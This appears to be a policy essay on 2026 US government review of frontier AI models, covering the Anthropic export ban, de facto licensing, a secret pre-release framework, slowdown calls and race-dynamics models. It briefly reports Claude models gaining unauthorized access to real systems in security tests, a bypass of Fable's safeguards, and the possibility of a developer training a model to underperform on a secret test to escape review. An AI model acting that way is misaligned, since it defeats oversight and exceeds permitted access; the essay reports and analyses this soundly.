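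The provisions that Commerce cited were also a poor fit for the ban. One concerns military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied to British citizens too. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have created a formal listing for model weights, which would have been a clearer basis for the ban.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the ban in court on 23 June, arguing that the models count as "informational materials". Congress wrote protections for exchanging such materials with foreigners into the sanctions laws. The government lifted the ban a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

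The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws. It added that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which officials had left alone.

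Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access began to return on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a license. Anthropic still deferred to officials after that requirement ended. MLex (2026) reports that the company described Mythos 5 as cleared only for organizations in the United States and said it would coordinate with the government before giving it to others.

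### Why analysts call it licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay showed the government was not treating Anthropic as a special case.

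| | What the June order describes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A voluntary agreement | A binding letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI |
| Test | A classified measure of hacking ability | Officials acted against Fable before the test could have been ready |
| Timing | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Fable went offline for 19 days after its release; GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for approval |
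| Licensing | No mandatory requirement | Fable's return and the broad release of GPT-5.6 both waited until officials agreed |

Adam Conner makes the fullest case for the label in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the order a licensing system that is voluntary only in name.

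Conner sees a stark contradiction between Commerce's action and the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. There may be no legal conflict, because that statement applies only to that section and Commerce acted under the export laws. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that had no basis in statute. Courts offer a company less protection when officials merely ask, since a company that agrees has no requirement to challenge.

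Most of these critics do not object to vetting itself. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials created the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, argues that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had not hired the experts they needed and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Brennan Center says the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had also lost a third of its staff. If Khan is right, the earlier light approach made the eventual intervention cruder and, for Anthropic, more expensive.

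### Security, rivalry or a grudge

Fear that adversaries would use Fable to hack American systems could explain why the government used export law, but not why the ban included allies. Critics now cited the race with China as a reason for the government to stop interfering, and Kahn (2026) collects their reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, found it absurd to bar Britons from the best American models while selling advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected the ban to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. RANE warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

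Others suspected that the ban was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later weakens this explanation, because OpenAI had no such dispute. Alarm about hacking therefore best explains why officials acted, though the dispute may still explain why Anthropic received a ban and OpenAI a request.

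Anthropic's own descriptions of its product had also supplied some of the reasons. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect the government to believe it.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Two days later, Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

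The hacking test has good reason to be secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepted that officials might classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that Trump's order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework.

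The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group asked for a quick decision because Congress might have to vote by 30 September on renewing legal protections for a related program, GOLD EAGLE. Companies and agencies use this clearinghouse to share information about software flaws.

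On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that officials had to provide:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- The only record they identified as covering the legal authority for the program is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version.
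- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were already clearing customers under the framework five weeks before they finished writing it. OpenAI had said only that it shared its partners' names with the government. The list suggests that officials did more than receive those names, though it does not identify the model in question.

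### Control over models and control over speech

The known reviews concern hacking, and there is no public evidence that officials have demanded different political answers in return for approval. But a government that can delay a product worth billions of dollars can ask for other things. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that this leverage could give Washington power like Beijing's over what models may say. Conner can easily imagine secret demands about content, given the administration's order against "woke AI". He also points out that nothing public would prevent officials from giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

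Chinese developers in some ways know more about what their government requires than American developers do. The CAC has published its rules, so a company can look up the forbidden subjects and the 90% pass mark. An American developer cannot read the framework unless officials show it to them. However, the Chinese assessment openly covers political opinions.

The First Amendment may limit how the United States vets models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. These could resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and promptly go to court to justify a ban. The June order sets a time limit for access but does not provide for court review. The government could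 answer that it is restricting a hacking tool, not ideas, much as it defended the TikTok law as a way to protect data.

### The calls to slow down

Some of the pressure for restraint came from inside the AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing new ones.

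OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. Eight days later Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

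*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead of China. Amodei also asked for stricter chip controls and action against distillation by Chinese companies. Both measures would lengthen the lead over China and so allow a longer slowdown.

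Amodei proposes that the United States use its lead over China to make time for safety work, while the usual race argument is that the lead must be protected whatever the consequences. But Chinese developers may be only a few months behind, in which case American companies can slow down by a few months at most. Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

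Trump rejected the idea the next day. ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing the country's edge over China. He proposed a meeting with industry leaders and told people not to panic. Two days later, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to help slow development.

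Sacks gave a different answer that did not depend on China. He told the executives that they set the pace themselves, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". He had a point, because a company can support a general slowdown without giving anything up until its competitors join. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others, which is a good reason to ask for a rule that binds every company.

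Amodei described such a rule in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic before the June ban, so it is weak evidence about the details of this plan. The waiting period, at least, would mainly burden the few developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

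The administration refused a general slowdown months after delaying models from two companies. The race argument alone cannot explain both decisions. One difference is that officials kept full discretion in June, whereas a law like the one Amodei wants would also define when they may intervene.

### Chinese reactions and the Paris Call

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to Amodei's proposal by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen's and Qi's articles, both published in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, go further. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that American worries about China were pushing safety aside. The experts in Qi's article see little difference between the American camps and think both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down."

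A Party newspaper is likely to choose experts who agree with the government. The experts' reading still has some basis, since Amodei did combine his call for safety with measures against Chinese developers. Treating the safety concerns as a pretext is less fair, because the companies had just published embarrassing evidence against their own models. None of the Chinese officials and experts in the two articles offered to slow China's own development.

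Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped the United States and China would agree to slow down together. Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump at the White House later in September, and AI was likely to be on the agenda. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the main international declaration of the autumn.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore sign without delaying a model or losing much to Chinese competitors.

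## Whether competition justifies lighter rules

Trump abandoned the first draft of his order on frontier models in May 2026 because, he told reporters in remarks quoted by Sheehan, "We're leading China." He added that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead. Opponents of state AI laws and companies that want to train on copyrighted work have used the same argument. The argument depends on claims about technology and regulation that outsiders can partly check.

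### The argument at its strongest

Someone can accept the race argument without objecting to every rule. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the concern as being that a rule might slow American developers more than foreign ones. A mandatory wait before training a stronger model could have that effect, but a ban on apps that undress people in photographs is very unlikely to, because nobody needs such an app to build a better model.

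Competition is a serious argument for relaxing a rule like the compulsory wait. AI systems already do much of the programming for their successors, and if they take over more of the research, a country that is a few months ahead could widen its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but accepts that AI far more capable than people could arrive very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. A government that regulated too little could add rules later, but one that lost the lead to a dictatorship might never regain it, and its own rules would not have protected anyone from the dictatorship's AI.

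Under what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, a state weakens oversight until it has secured its lead. In his summary, supporters believe that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. Few people defend so extreme a version. Sam Altman, for one, asked the Senate in May 2025 for sensible regulation that would not slow companies down. But Abiri is right that the policy needs three assumptions:

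1. A lead gained through lighter rules lasts.
2. Rules slow companies enough to matter.
3. Being first makes a country safer overall, even after counting the new dangers of fast development with little supervision.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against a lasting American lead comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and far more private investment. Abiri explains that AI knowledge spreads quickly because developers publish their models, researchers change jobs and costs fall. The price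 of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years.

In April 2026, CAISI estimated a larger gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro trailing the American frontier by about eight months. Its method, borrowed from school testing, used the pattern of right and wrong answers from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months.

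Estimates of the gap differ so much because they depend on how hard the test is. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On abstract puzzles the scores were 46% and 79%, and on hacking challenges 32% and 71%. Two good models will get similar scores on an easy test because both get nearly everything right. Abiri's MMLU figure is therefore weaker evidence of the gap's size. Chatbot Arena has a similar problem, since most users don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

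CAISI's estimate also has limits. It covers only publicly available models, and other Chinese developers have released strong models since April. CAISI is a government body with an interest in the result, though it chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores.

An eight-month lag supports part of Abiri's claim, since any particular American advance stays exclusive for less than a year. But a country that keeps advancing can stay eight months ahead for a long time, and CAISI's data show roughly that pattern. Abiri's figures also end in early 2025, when the gap was unusually small. Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage because they have more money and computing power.

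As a rough estimate, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would take two or three months from an eight-month lead. If each wait delayed the whole frontier and Chinese developers lost no time themselves, three or four waits would use up the lead.

If regulation slowed American AI companies, Chinese developers might slow down too, because many of them train on the answers of American models. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat. The comparison works better once China has caught up, because until then Chinese developers can still copy what American companies have already released.

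### How much rules slow companies

China provides the most relevant evidence on whether rules slow AI companies. Sheehan points out that for four years China had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations, and in that time it largely caught up with the United States. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules, but their progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country cannot regulate AI heavily and still compete.

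China's experience is less informative about rules on research, because the Interim Measures exempted it. Companies could keep improving a model while they waited for permission to release it. Zhang, who considers those rules deliberately lenient, would also expect them to have burdened companies less than their length suggests. A rule that delays the training of new models, as Amodei's would, could therefore slow companies more than the Chinese rules did.

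Abiri cites two Chinese approval times that seem to conflict. He notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months, to show that China is no "wild west". He also writes that most leading Chinese models passed the approval process within weeks, to show that oversight need not halt deployment. Both times apply to Ernie Bot, because the shorter one leaves out the months in which companies waited for the rules to take effect.

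To explain Europe's technology gap, Abiri relies on Bradford, who attributes most of it to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and inflexible labor markets. This explanation is convincing for the past, since Europe fell behind long before the AI Act, but it doesn't show that complying with the Act costs little.

Most of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it proves less than he claims:

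- Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision. They got to market 40% faster, and a separate study found that they raised 15% more money. This is evidence for flexible supervision, and says little about strict rules.
- American drug reviews became much faster after a 1992 law let the regulator charge companies fees. The median fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A well-funded regulator is clearly better than a poor one, but a review of 9.9 months would still outlast the lead that CAISI measured.
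- California's electric car rules helped to create Tesla. They did so by creating demand for a new product, which a safety test for chatbots would not do.
- In one survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main cause of growth in "digital assets", which means cryptocurrencies. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI.

Abiri also gives an example that weakens his own argument. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. The evidence as a whole supports the modest conclusion that some rules cost companies little and a badly designed one can cost them a lot, but not his stronger claim that the conflict between safety and speed is "largely illusory".

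### Whether being first makes a country safer

Abiri argues that dropping safeguards harms national security. He expects more fake media and cyberattacks in the near future. He fears that models will help more people make biological weapons over the next few years, and that systems nobody can control will follow. The biological danger is his best example, because screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models before release both depend on rules, and an engineered disease would threaten Americans whichever country led in AI.

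Rendall and colleagues add dangers that come from the race itself. The United States might lose. A race could also lead to war, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might each expect to win. A government that feared a rival was about to pull ahead could be quicker to attack in a crisis. Companies in a hurry might also build something that escapes human control, and then it would matter little who had finished first. This last danger applies to a race toward superintelligence and has little to do with rules on hiring software or watermarks.

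Abiri goes too far when he writes that deregulation "yields no near-term security dividend". Even a few months can be valuable in hacking, because whoever has the better tool first can repair software before attackers find the same flaws. If lighter rules produced such a tool sooner, that would be a real benefit. Still, Anthropic used its head start with Mythos by restricting access to the model, so the case supports having a lead more than it supports having no safeguards.

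His argument about propaganda has a different weakness. He argues that only regulation can meaningfully suppress AI misinformation, for instance through labels that record where a picture came from. But a Russian intelligence unit running a downloaded model will not label its fakes. Labels can help people confirm that a picture is genuine, which is useful but falls far short of suppressing fakes.

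### A two-state example

A small example shows how these assumptions fit together. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real country.

Two states each decide whether to keep or drop their AI safety rules. If both keep them, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one drops them, its companies take the lead, so it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both drop them, neither leads and each gets 2. A state that drops its rules also suffers a domestic harm, h, such as more fraud or more mistakes in hospitals. The table shows one state's payoffs.

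| | The other state keeps its rules | The other state drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps its rules | 3 | 1 |
| This state drops its rules | 4 − h | 2 − h |

If h is zero, a state always does better by dropping its rules. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state keeps its rules, and 2 instead of 1 if the other state drops them. Both states therefore drop their rules and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of the race argument are right that it would be a mistake here for a state to be the only one keeping its rules, but both states would gain from an enforceable agreement to keep them.

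If dropping its rules causes a state some harm, h, the state gains by dropping them while its rival keeps its own only if 4 − h is more than 3. It gains by dropping them after its rival has done so only if 2 − h is more than 1. Both conditions require h to be below 1. If h is 1.5, a state that drops its rules gets 2.5 instead of 3 in the first case and 0.5 instead of 1 in the second, so it should keep them whatever its rival does.

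Leading alone is worth less if the rival soon catches up. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.5, a state that drops its rules alone gets 3.5 − h, so it benefits only if h is below 0.5. If its rival has dropped its rules, the state still benefits from doing the same if h is below 1, because the loss from falling behind is unchanged.

With h between 0.5 and 1, each state therefore does best by copying the other. Suppose h is 0.7. If the other state keeps its rules, a state gets 3 for keeping its own and 2.8 for dropping them. If the other has dropped its rules, the state gets 1 for keeping its own and 1.3 for dropping them. Two cautious states can stay cautious without a treaty, as long as each knows what the other is doing. But a state that wrongly believes its rival has dropped its rules can drop its own in response, which leaves both worse off. In January 2025 David Sacks wrote that Biden's executive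 order had hamstrung American companies and that China would "obviously not" do the same, but China had already had binding rules for chatbots for well over a year.

A short lead should also make falling behind less harmful. If the state that falls behind gets 1.5 instead of 1, a state gains from dropping the rules only when h is below 0.5, whatever the other state does.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, makes a similar point without the numbers in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026). He compares AI regulation with air pollution rules. Americans benefit from cleaner air whatever China does, so nobody would say that the United States should have no Clean Air Act until China passes one. AI companies must already obey American laws on fraud and libel, and Sunstein thinks a new regulator could go somewhat further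 on the same principle. In the example's terms, h is large for these rules and the gain from dropping them is small.

Sunstein adds that the rules must not stifle desirable innovation or endanger American interests. For instance, a rule against AI hacking could do harm if it also held back AI that defends against hackers. These conditions don't settle the hardest cases. In a comment on the essay, Matt Reardon objected that the current debate is mostly about rules strict enough to prevent an existential disaster, and that such rules restrict the work that could decide the race.

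Disasters of that kind would also cross borders, so suppose that each state's harm falls equally on the other. Both states still make the same choices, because a state cannot prevent its rival's accidents by keeping its own rules. With the original numbers and h at 0.9, both drop their rules, and each ends up with only 0.2. Domestic rules alone will not solve this problem, so it is the best reason for an agreement with China.

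### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

A well-known model deals with exactly this sort of shared disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more for winning than taking risks does.
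- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s its level of precaution, so precautions directly reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

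Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same safety level s, and one team then lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

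The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Having more rivals raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. Enmity also raises the risk because a team that hates its rivals will accept more danger to stop them from winning.

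Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, so it drops nearly all of them when a rival is close. Additional teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

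The result for a known lead partly supports the race argument, since a team that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. Amodei's plan to use the American lead for safety work follows the same logic. A government that drops its safety rules to get ahead gets this benefit only if it later uses the lead to be careful.

The model leaves out governments. It has no law setting a minimum for s, no voters who suffer smaller harms before the race ends, and no way to copy the winner. It also assumes that skipping precautions makes a team faster, so it cannot be evidence that safety rules slow companies down. Governments can change the teams' incentives. If several of the leading teams are in one country, its government can require the same precautions of all of them, so that none loses to a domestic rival by being careful.

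### Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the idea of an American-Chinese race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He says the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. In his view, the real race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between American companies, and people use the story about China to justify progress regardless of the consequences, including policies that benefit those companies at other people's expense.

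If he is right, the United States could regulate most of the competitors without China's agreement. His description of China is partly convincing. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that American policy could provoke it into doing so. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the competition as a whole. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. China clearly wants to lead in some areas, even if it is not aiming for superintelligence.

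People who promote the story of an AI race have mixed motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some are sincere, but says others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments. *The three main doctrines* quotes two Axios journalists who recalled that Biden's senior officials talked constantly about China in private and said that keeping it from winning mattered more than anything else. Those officials were probably sincere, since they had no audience to persuade, but they may have been wrong about China's aims.

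### Whether race framing changes public opinion

Only a few studies test how race rhetoric affects public opinion. The best design shows different messages to randomly chosen groups. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American experiment published in January 2019, used this design. A short article urging the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China hardly changed respondents' views. An article warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk, reduced support for more military spending on AI by 27%. A similar warning quoting Stephen Hawking had little effect, so the choice of messenger or chance may partly explain the drop. The questions covered military investment and cooperation with China, but not domestic regulation.

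A poll by America's New Majority Project comes closer to that question. At first, 66% of respondents wanted to limit rapid AI development and 19% wanted policies that allowed it. The pollsters then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, and support for limits fell to 50%. The framing seems to have had a considerable effect, but it did not produce a majority for speed. Because the same people answered twice and there was no comparison group, some may have changed their answers only because the pollsters seemed to expect it.

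Other polls included a drawback of regulation in the question. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), about eight in ten voters chose careful development even though the option for speed mentioned China. An April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters asked about the trade-off more directly. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats.

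None of these three polls shows how the same people would have answered if the question had not mentioned a cost or China, and wording can matter a great deal. When the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In the same survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which the campaign against state laws had at first tried to do.

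Americans also care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their worry about Chinese leadership at least as high. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the country to lead. The two surveys used different questions and scales, so their figures are not comparable. Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although CAISI's measurements two months earlier had put the United States ahead.

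The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules. In every country, respondents preferred packages that put safety before innovation. On average, they also preferred international to national regulation.
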